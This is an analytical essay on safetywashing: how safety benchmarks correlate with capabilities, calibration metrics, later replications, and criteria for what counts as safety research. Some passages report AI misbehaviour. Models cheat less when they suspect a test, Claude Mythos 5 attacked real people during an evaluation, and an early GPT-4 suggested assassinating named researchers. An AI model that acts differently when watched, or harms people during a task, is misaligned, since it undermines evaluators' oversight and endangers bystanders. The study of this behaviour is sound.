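Next they find the table's first principal component. If each model is a point with twelve coordinates, one for each benchmark, this is the direction in which the points are most spread out. In practice it is a list of weights, and a model's capabilities score is a weighted sum:

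Capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. Benchmarks whose results rise and fall with results on the others get larger weights. The component accounts for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so one number captures most of the differences between models.

Finally, they rank the models by capabilities score and again by their results on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score means a safer model. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For n models with no ties, it is

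ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage, so 82.2% means ρ = 0.822.

As a check, they repeat the last step using the computation used to train each model instead of its capabilities score. They estimate this computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). Among base models, the two measures are closely correlated, at 96.5%.

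### An example with five models

The models and scores in this table are invented. The first three score columns are capability benchmarks, and the last two are safety benchmarks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Moral questions | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 30 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Birch | 40 | 70 | 10 | 55 | 80 |
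| Cedar | 50 | 65 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Elm | 60 | 75 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Fir | 70 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 50 |

Ash scores 20 points below the average for knowledge and 10 below the average for reasoning. Reasoning scores are half as spread out, so both results become −1.41 after rescaling. Its mathematics result becomes −0.71. The first principal component has weights of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54 and accounts for about 85% of the variance. Ash's capabilities score is therefore

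(0.62 × −1.41) + (0.57 × −1.41) + (0.54 × −0.71) ≈ −2.06

The others score −1.20 (Birch), −0.40 (Cedar), 1.61 (Elm) and 2.06 (Fir).

The ranking on moral questions is the same except that Birch and Cedar swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks they add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

A company that replaced Ash with Fir would be safetywashing if it advertised that its model's score on moral questions had doubled, because any model as capable as Fir would probably have scored about as well. Greater capability would not explain a doubled score for resisting jailbreaks.

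### Results for real models

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They call any correlation below 40% low.

These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with computation |
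|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answering questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | drawing correct inferences from text chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people prefer, as judged by another model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
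| GPQA | answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | not favouring stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | resisting jailbreaks built by an optimisation program | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
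| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capabilities. One of these was ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped to create.

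Benchmarks on the same topic can differ greatly in how closely their scores correlate with general capability. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more prone to safetywashing than tests of behaviour, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

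Robustness tests also differ in how closely they track general capability. AdvGLUE takes questions from an older language test, GLUE, and adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences. Its correlation with capabilities is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for GLUE, so these changes did little to make it a separate test. Jailbreak resistance, by contrast, tended to be slightly worse in more capable models. For image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel, correlates at 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to deliberately altered images correlates at −41.8%.

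The WMDP result is nearly inevitable, because a model loses points for every question it gets right. It is still useful evidence against the idea that progress makes everything safer. Growth in capability helps a model avoid misconceptions, but it also gives the model more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

The GPQA result is less damaging than it looks, because GPQA was designed for experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. The main result of such an experiment is whether the supervisor reaches the right answer, which a model's own score does not measure. Ren and colleagues reply that existing evaluations do not separate oversight from general capability, and that much of the work has turned into finding ways to raise scores in mathematics and question answering.

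### Why one measure of calibration follows accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues compared two measures. RMS (root mean square) calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and what turns out to be true. Lower is better for both, so Ren and colleagues reversed the scores before calculating correlations.

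Among chat models answering MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

The reason is that the Brier score contains a second ingredient. Let c be a model's confidence in its chosen answer, and p the proportion of answers at that level of confidence that are correct. For the version of the score that considers only the chosen answer,

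Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, the refinement term, shrinks towards zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, whether or not its stated confidence matches that accuracy.

Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.24. Another model assigns 99% confidence to every answer but is right only 90% of the time. It makes ten times as many mistakes as its confidence implies, yet its Brier score is much better, at 0.09² + (0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.10.

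The Brier score works well for comparing ways to calibrate a single model, because the model's accuracy stays roughly the same. It is less reliable for comparing different models, whose accuracy can differ. RMS calibration error is not always independent of accuracy either. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, the correlation for chat models was 47.9%, above the paper's limit for a "low" correlation. Rescaling each model's confidence lowered it to −7.0%.

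### How safetywashing happens

Capability gains can pass as safety progress without anyone lying. Ren and colleagues describe how work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher gets labeled as safety research by association, even if the same paper from other authors would count as ordinary capabilities research. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching, and a safety score that correlates with general capability gives them something to report. Researchers also have a reason to describe their work as safety research when they apply to funders who care about safety.

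Warnings from a benchmark's creators do little to stop developers from reporting capability measures as safety metrics. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes, each based on a passage. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so. In the disambiguated version, the passage does contain the answer, so the questions mainly test reading, and BBQ's creators included them for comparison. Scores on the disambiguated version have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous version. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported the disambiguated score as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

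Researchers could agree to compare safety methods only on the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that this norm would last once a benchmark became popular. Early research on corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the metric, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term.

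They recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capabilities, try to keep that correlation low, and check it again as training methods change. They also say developers should claim better safety only if safety has improved relative to capability. These recommendations apply to benchmarks that researchers compete to improve on. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), adamk, Ren and colleagues explain that they did not mean diagnostic tests, which check whether a model has reached some dangerous level of ability.

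### Working on what scale will not fix

That post's title refers to Sutton's bitter lesson about the power of more computation, which Ren and colleagues apply to choosing safety problems. If a benchmark captures a real safety property but is highly correlated with capabilities, future models will probably do better on it without help from safety researchers. They therefore recommend that safety researchers work on properties that stay the same or get worse as models grow, such as sycophancy, hazardous knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks.

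They also propose an unusual standard for success, under which the best safety technique is one that makes safety improve with scale once developers adopt it widely, so that researchers can move on to something else. adamk and colleagues add that safety researchers may have only a small share of the available computation if AI begins to automate AI research. They do not want that share used for goals that amount to making models smarter.

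Ren and colleagues are harsher about what they call alignment theory, meaning abstract, often multi-step arguments about which technical problems matter. For most areas, the paper sets out plausible arguments on both sides before giving the data. One argument for robustness research, for example, is that a person who resists poisons is no more intelligent for it, so robustness and intelligence must be separate. An argument against it is that no true superintelligence would be fooled by a few altered pixels. Neither argument would have predicted the whole pattern, since the correlations were high for some robustness benchmarks and negative for others. The paper concludes that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research on machine-learning safety. In their post, Ren and colleagues limit this criticism to arguments about how deep learning behaves, and credit early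 theorists with useful concepts such as corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The paper reports no test in which people predicted the correlations in advance and were scored, which is how one would show that intuitive arguments predict badly. Hendrycks wrote the arguments on both sides, so the study mostly shows that someone can construct a plausible argument for either answer. The claim about altered pixels concerns a superintelligence, so a benchmark result from 2024 can't refute it. The practical advice to measure the correlation instead of guessing it doesn't depend on the conclusion.

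### Do the correlations describe the benchmarks or the models?

A commenter on the post pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, which could make a safety score rise with capability. The commenter also expected WMDP's correlation with capability to turn positive if developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their strongest models. Anyone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

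This can easily happen with the invented models. If Fir's developer trains it to resist jailbreaks and its score rises from 50 to 90, the correlation jumps from −0.3 to 0.5, even though no model's capabilities have changed. A reader who sees only the new correlation might conclude that scale will solve jailbreaks, when the improvement came from deliberate safety work.

A technique that makes safety improve with scale also makes the benchmark look like a poor measure of safety, which is awkward for the paper's standard of success.

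In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and do not show a causal connection. Ren and colleagues had not claimed that the correlations would persist in stronger models or after new safety techniques. adamk saw them as a practical starting point for finding problems that scale won't solve, and thought the method made most sense for models from the same class or family. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, which would allow a small test of this kind, but Ren and colleagues report only the correlations for all the chat models together.

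Their separate results for base models offer some evidence on the commenter's point:

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 70.3% | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 30.8% | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | −31.6% | 28.5% |
| GCG | −61.5% | −28.4% |
| TAP | −78.7% | −42.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |

According to the paper, its analysis generally doesn't change markedly with base models. This is true at the top of the table, but two bias results change sign and the jailbreak correlations are far more negative. Weak base models probably "resist" jailbreaks mainly because they can't carry out the harmful requests, while strong ones can. The training that turns base models into chat models seems to offset much of this disadvantage for stronger models, but it also changes many other things about a model, so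 these figures can't isolate the effect of safety training.

With only 26 models, chance could also have affected the results. Even if the models were all independent, a rough 95% confidence interval would run from −64% to +11% for the human jailbreak correlation and from 62% to 92% for ETHICS. The high correlations are therefore secure for models of that period, but some of the modest negative ones could easily be zero.

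### Small differences and poor tests

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models' scores. If five models, from least to most capable, scored 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 on a safety benchmark, its correlation with capability would be 100%. But those differences would be too small to advertise as a breakthrough, and a safety technique that added five points would clearly stand out.

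Another commenter made this point about the paper's brief mention of "slope", how steeply a safety score rises with capability, and suggested reporting the spread of scores directly. adamk largely agreed that a benchmark with a high correlation and a small spread is less open to safetywashing, but added that scores can bunch together for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's quality. On MoralChoice, another of the study's ethics tests, most models scored around 100%, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

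A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example from R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if records of an AI agent's actions are safe. One possible score is the proportion of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless. Its correlation with MMLU is only 0.16, but a program that called every record harmless would get a perfect score. R-Judge's headline score is also flawed, because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.690 and beat five of the 21 models tested, all of which can tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

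### Does a problem that improves with scale still need work?

The advice to leave correlated safety problems to capabilities researchers assumes that their work will improve safety enough, and soon enough. A rank correlation can't show whether it will, because the correlation would be the same whether the best model failed on 30% of dangerous requests or on 0.3%. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's own plot, even perfect accuracy would leave anomaly detection well short of perfect.

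The remaining failures may matter most. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a safety claim has to rule out the worst cases, so the 0.1% of trials that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%. If AI systems perform an operation a million times, as in Critch's example, that score would still mean about a thousand failures. Scale may also fix a problem only after people have put less capable systems in charge of something important.

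A high correlation could also mean that the benchmark fails to capture the safety problem at all. Alignment researchers worry about cases in which a very capable system competently pursues the wrong goal. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations that another model grades for helpfulness, and a system with a dangerous goal could do very well on it. Ren and colleagues likewise argue that if such cases persist in stronger models, current alignment benchmarks miss them. This is a reason to build a better benchmark rather than to stop working on alignment.

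Someone who finds a high correlation therefore has to choose between two opposite responses. If the benchmark measures the property well, researchers can rely on scaling to solve the problem. If it doesn't, they may have no evidence about the problem and should study it more. The correlation is the same in both cases, so the choice requires judging what the benchmark measures, which is the kind of reasoning the authors hoped to replace with data.

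### Have later studies found the same pattern?

The strongest chat models in the 2024 study were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models for technical reasons, and their appendix shows GPT-4o well ahead of every chat model they tested. The exact percentages describe that generation of models. They expected some to change, because TruthfulQA had been less correlated with capabilities among weaker models, and they thought sycophancy might also become more correlated with them as models improved.

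The closest study to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), in which Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators meant to measure and compared model rankings within and between groups, without calculating a capabilities score. They excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems. Among the rest, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

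BBQ was again a problem, because accuracy on it followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than the other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial model releases, two years after Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for a similar practice.

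They also found that a test's format can affect how models rank more than its subject does. Benchmarks on which another AI model grades free-form answers tended to rank models alike, even when the benchmarks were meant to measure different things. A benchmark's low correlation with multiple-choice capability tests may therefore partly reflect a difference in format.

Wang and colleagues tested agents and found that correlations between benchmarks depend heavily on which models are included. Two safety benchmarks seemed to conflict when seven models were tested, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. When they drew seven of those 18 at random, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative, in a quarter of the draws. They also measured how general knowledge correlated with avoiding blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation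 was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40, a difference that could be due to chance. Among models from the same developer, it averaged −0.14. Models with similar knowledge differed in safety from one developer to another, as one would expect if safety depends partly on training choices.

Some researchers have adopted the 2024 method or its main recommendation. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, reports how its measures correlate with general capability across eight models. The correlation is 0.906 for one measure and 0.239 for another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' code and data to select nine benchmarks that it calls "safetywashing-proof", including the sycophancy and jailbreak tests. That label is too strong, because a low or negative correlation among models from 2024 does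 not protect a benchmark against developers training later models to do well on it, or against the changes that Ren and colleagues expected.

No major developer appears to publish capabilities correlations alongside its safety results, and nobody seems to have repeated the full analysis on the leading models of 2026. This may reflect the field's habits more than any flaw in the method. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim.

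### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. By 2026, this assumption had become doubtful, because the most capable models were getting better at recognising tests. Monitoring models in ordinary use could partly make up for unreliable tests, but there are signs that this is getting harder too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

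A model can recognise a test without behaving any differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, discusses a measure that takes this into account. An investigator examines the model's internal activity for signs that it treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

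A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a forbidden shortcut, and added an opening line to tell them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

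Suppose that a model misbehaves in 30% of tempting situations when it suspects nothing and in 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of an evaluation's cases, the evaluators will observe misbehaviour in

(0.8 × 30%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 25%

of them. If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test in 90% of cases, they will observe 7.5%. The benchmark score improves greatly, while behaviour in ordinary use may not have changed at all.

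If more capable models are better at recognising tests, this would also produce a positive capabilities correlation. Someone following the bitter lesson would conclude that scale was solving the problem and stop working on it. Controlling for capability would not fully correct the error, because a safety technique could teach a model to recognise tests without making it more capable in general. Evaluators can reduce the error by running the same task with and without clues that it is a test, as peralice did, but a capable model may notice clues they missed.

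Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to believe nothing is real.

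## What makes research "safety" research, and do classifiers agree on it?

Ren and colleagues' correlations help people judge benchmarks, but most papers don't introduce a benchmark. Funders, conference organisers and researchers who count papers still have to decide which ones are safety research. They use several criteria, and a paper can easily pass one and fail another.

Work on hallucination shows the difficulty. A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were a fact. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 medical questions right and 40 wrong. One team trains it to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, and it then gets 60 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 30. Another team trains the original model on more medical texts, and it then gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Both teams have cut hallucinations by three quarters, and either could call its work safety research.

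### Aims, problems and measurements

One criterion is the researcher's goal. A commenter on Richard Ngo's essay *Defining alignment research* (2024) proposed defining alignment research as work whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned, and capabilities research as work whose main goal is to make them more capable. The commenter thought motives were easier to judge than consequences, because people usually state their motives and researchers know their own motives much better than the long-term effects of their work.

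Ngo objected that someone who trains a cutting-edge model to study alignment on it would count as an alignment researcher, while someone who just wants to understand neural networks would not. A reader couldn't tell from Chris Olah's interpretability papers which group he belongs to, though Ngo credits him with doing more for alignment than almost anyone. Ngo also worried that grants would go to people who professed the right beliefs. The participant replied that funders should judge a proposal by how useful the work would be, and that the definition was mainly advice for people choosing what to work on. The definition works better as advice, because researchers only have to check their own motives.

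Classifiers more often go by the problem a paper addresses. A list of problems, such as Hendrycks and Mazeika's four kinds of safety research, lets people sort papers without knowing the authors, but the results depend on what is on the list. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) named several lines of work, including honest AI and anomaly detection, that might reduce large-scale risks more than they increase AI's usefulness. Its reviewers sometimes disagreed with the examples.

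Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend another criterion, separability, which is whether a method measurably improves safety more than it improves general capability. It can't be used to classify purely theoretical papers.

### Ngo's two axes

Ngo thinks "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful mainly for describing AI systems. We can ask how capable a model is and what goals it pursues, but people may use a single paper to change both. He gives three reasons not to sort research by its effects.

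The effects of research are hard to foresee, because great discoveries often connect subjects in unexpected ways. Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that govern all life. In AI, Ngo expects scalable oversight to become important for producing training data, once people need help to label a model's outputs correctly. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about where the danger lies. Those who think alignment is very difficult are more likely to regard most existing research as useless or harmful. Most machine-learning research fits neither label. It improves performance in some narrow area and is unlikely to generalise very far, so Ngo calls it applications research.

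Ngo prefers to sort research by how people do it. One axis runs from average performance to the worst case. Most researchers try to improve averages, but the misbehaviour that worries alignment researchers may be very rare and may happen mainly when a model predicts that it will go undetected. Ngo compares this to computer security, which requires different skills from ordinary programming and seldom gets done unless a team makes it a priority.

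The other axis runs from engineering, which aims to make things work, to science, which aims to understand them. Within science, Ngo favours studying what happens inside a model over studying its behaviour. He compares machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists held that nobody could study mental states scientifically. In his view, the core of the alignment problem is that people can't deduce a system's motives from its behaviour.

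These are his central examples:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | scaling (building larger models) | training on human feedback | adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | the study of training algorithms | scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do) |
| Science of cognition | finding human concepts inside a model | reverse-engineering a model's internal algorithms | agent foundations |

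Ngo uses "alignment research" for work near the bottom right and "capabilities research" for work near the top left. He accepts that the exact placements are subjective.

A commenter on Ngo's essay reframes both axes and adds two more. The first becomes whether research explains the mechanism behind a result, since someone can look inside a network and learn only that performance rises when they adjust a certain setting. The second replaces the worst case with a distinction between robust methods, which people need when even one failure is unacceptable, and fragile ones, which they can repair after each failure. The new axes are whether the research covers people as well as machines, because people are often confused about what they want an AI system to do, and whether its claims are precise. The commenter thinks fragile, surface-level work is often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely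 to be enough to solve alignment.

An assessor has the advantage of being able to apply all these axes by reading the paper, but a high position doesn't guarantee a good effect. Agent foundations occupies Ngo's most favourable corner, although Critch gave it only 3/10 for helpfulness in 2020. The participant who preferred to go by motives suspected that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations might do harm. Ngo agreed that a paper's place on the spectrum should also depend on how feasible the research is. Considering feasibility wouldn't solve every problem, because a military laboratory that made an autonomous weapon reliable in the rarest conditions would also be doing worst-case research.

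### Who will use the result?

Critch argues that no area of technical research, including alignment, is certain to help humanity. Whether an idea makes people safer depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Someone building a dangerous AI system can get help from an obedient AI and answers from a truthful one. He still holds his 2020 view that advances in alignment almost always bring powerful AI sooner, because companies use them to ship products faster and build better tools for their own engineers.

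He doesn't think speed is always harmful. He was glad OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to grips with AI. He advises researchers to picture explicitly how other people will apply their ideas, though he admits he has no simple method for doing this. He also warns that large alliances attract members by blurring words such as "safety", "alignment" and "security", which may be one reason the definitions remain vague.

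Another proposal is to drop both labels and assess how research affects each risk. Scalable oversight, for example, gives AI systems more accurate feedback, so they are less likely to learn goals that conflict with human goals. It also makes the systems easier to sell, which may cause misuse, arms races and deceptive alignment to happen sooner. An assessor would estimate each effect separately, and "safety research" would mean research directions that are better for humanity than most others.

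Both approaches depend on forecasts. A comment on the online post *a note about differential technological development* points out that most of the ways research could advance alignment haven't happened yet, so researchers can reach whatever conclusion suits their work. Listing the risks separately doesn't prevent this, but it gives critics specific claims to challenge.

The two medical teams get different results under these criteria:

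| Criterion | Team that teaches the model to say "I don't know" | Team that adds medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Author's aim | safety research if the team mainly wants to protect patients, capabilities research if it mainly wants a better model | the same |
| Problem addressed | safety research if the list of problems includes truthfulness | the same |
| Measured separability | probably safety research, as the model knows no more than before | capabilities research, as correct answers rise from 60 to 90 |
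| Ngo's axes | closer to alignment if the team studies how the model represents its own ignorance, closer to capabilities if it only lowers the average error rate | close to capabilities, or applications research if the gain is confined to medicine |
| Axes added in reply | better if the team explains why the model guesses, states its claims precisely and studies how patients react to a refusal | poor if the team reports only a higher score |
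| Critch's question about users | good in a careful hospital, bad if a reckless developer uses the method to sell an unsafe system | the same, with the added danger that a poisoner could use the knowledge |
| Risk by risk | fewer medical mistakes, but people may trust the model with more important decisions | fewer medical mistakes, but more help with misuse |

An assessor can identify a paper's topic by reading it and can test its effect on capabilities. Predicting who will use it, or how it will affect each risk, is much harder. But these predictions come closest to what the assessor wants to know, which is how much the paper changes the probability of catastrophe.

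### Two ways for alignment work to backfire

Guest and colleagues define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. They think alignment work is extremely valuable, but describe several problems that could cause it to increase large-scale risks. Two of these problems are particularly important for deciding what counts as safety research.

The relative progress problem arises when alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities more than it speeds up safeguards. This can happen when safety techniques make a product more profitable, or when capabilities researchers describe their work as risk reduction to get money meant for alignment. Guest and colleagues think funders would struggle to keep such projects out, because reasonable people disagree about which kind of progress a project mainly serves, and both kinds require similar computers and expertise. Large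 funding programmes with vague definitions of safety are the most vulnerable to this problem.

Warnings about AI can also attract people to it, because an argument that AI could be very dangerous usually implies that it could be very powerful. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were all founded partly because of concern about large-scale risks. Guest and colleagues suspect that further warnings now have little of this effect, since AI's potential power already gets so much attention.

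The bad principal problem arises when the person or institution that a system serves wants to do harm. A totalitarian government could use a well-aligned system for mass surveillance. Better alignment makes the system more useful to such a government and less likely to cause an accident that might discourage the government from using it.

The same research can reduce misuse if the principal is a company and the person with bad intentions is a customer, because a model that does what the company wants will refuse the customer's request. OpenAI had trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users but not yet to be harmless. When a tester pretended to be an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names. OpenAI never intended to release that version. But anyone with a copy of a model's weights can become its principal, and Guest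 and colleagues cite work showing that people could largely remove a language model's safety features for a few hundred dollars.

A classifier that sorts papers by topic would put a training method in the same category whether a careful company or a totalitarian government adopted it. Ngo's axes wouldn't separate the two cases either. Critch's question about users would separate them, but the answer may change years after publication if somebody else obtains the method or the model.

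### When one safety goal conflicts with another

A funder might at least hope that everyone working on alignment wants the same thing. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word covers three goals that can conflict:

| Goal | What people try to align | What they align it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | a model's measurable behaviour on particular tasks | the developer's intentions |
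| Social judiciousness | AI systems in use, including their social setting | an outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | the aims of future systems at or above human level | aims that don't lead to a takeover |

A recommendation system that maximises clicks as its developer intended succeeds at task reliability, but it fails at social judiciousness if it makes people addicted or divides them politically.

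Hallucination is their main example of a conflict involving takeover. People worried about misinformation want models to make fewer false statements, but someone worried about takeover may object that this makes models more competent. A misaligned system with a more accurate view of the world could have better situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. It could then scheme more effectively or deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities. From this viewpoint, reducing hallucinations may be undesirable without specific countermeasures.

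This concern seems stronger for the team that adds knowledge than for the team that teaches the model to admit ignorance. But learning to admit ignorance could also help a schemer, since a system that recognises the limits of its knowledge can avoid careless mistakes. Jha and colleagues don't provide evidence that either effect occurs, and they leave it to future research to measure how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase abilities relevant to scheming.

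They have firmer evidence that hallucination can get worse when a model improves in other ways. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people. A developer who looked only at mathematics scores would have missed this.

There is also evidence that measures meant to make models safer can harm particular groups. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI research treats harm to Black people, cites papers that found that toxic-language filters and alignment training harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. This shows that safety goals sometimes conflict in practice, though it isn't evidence about catastrophic risk.

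The three goals do not always conflict. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering training data and having outsiders test models, serves all of them reasonably well. But they note that outside tests vary widely, so an auditor may check whether a model can copy itself when the public is more worried about discrimination.

They also conclude that no single ideal of alignment could include all three goals, because the same method can help one and harm another, but this doesn't follow. Doctors can still ask whether a drug improves a patient's health overall when it helps the heart and damages the liver. Someone who cares about the total probability of catastrophe can likewise weigh fewer accidents against a greater chance of takeover. The conflict does mean that they can't tell from the label "alignment" whether a method lowers that total.

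### Two studies that sorted thousands of papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, and first kept those that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. The safety list included specific phrases such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", but also "truthfulness", "explainability" and even "validation", a common word in machine learning. On 225 papers labelled by people, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41%.

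They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the main topic of the 11,831 remaining papers as safety, ethics or neither, based on their titles and abstracts. Their instructions described safety as the technical challenge of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended, and listed interpretability as an example. This left 6,442 papers.

Two people then checked 120 of its decisions. They agreed with each other on 111. One agreed with the model on 109, and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 for the two people's agreement with each other. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. But 0.925 is also the uncorrected rate of agreement (111 out of 120), so the true kappa is probably lower. The check still suggests that the model followed its instructions well.

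Silva classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years, using a different language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and no keywords. The model placed each paper in one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva defined safety as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophic risk involving highly capable systems. Silva chose this narrow definition because it matches the risks that lead AI companies to act under their own safety frameworks.

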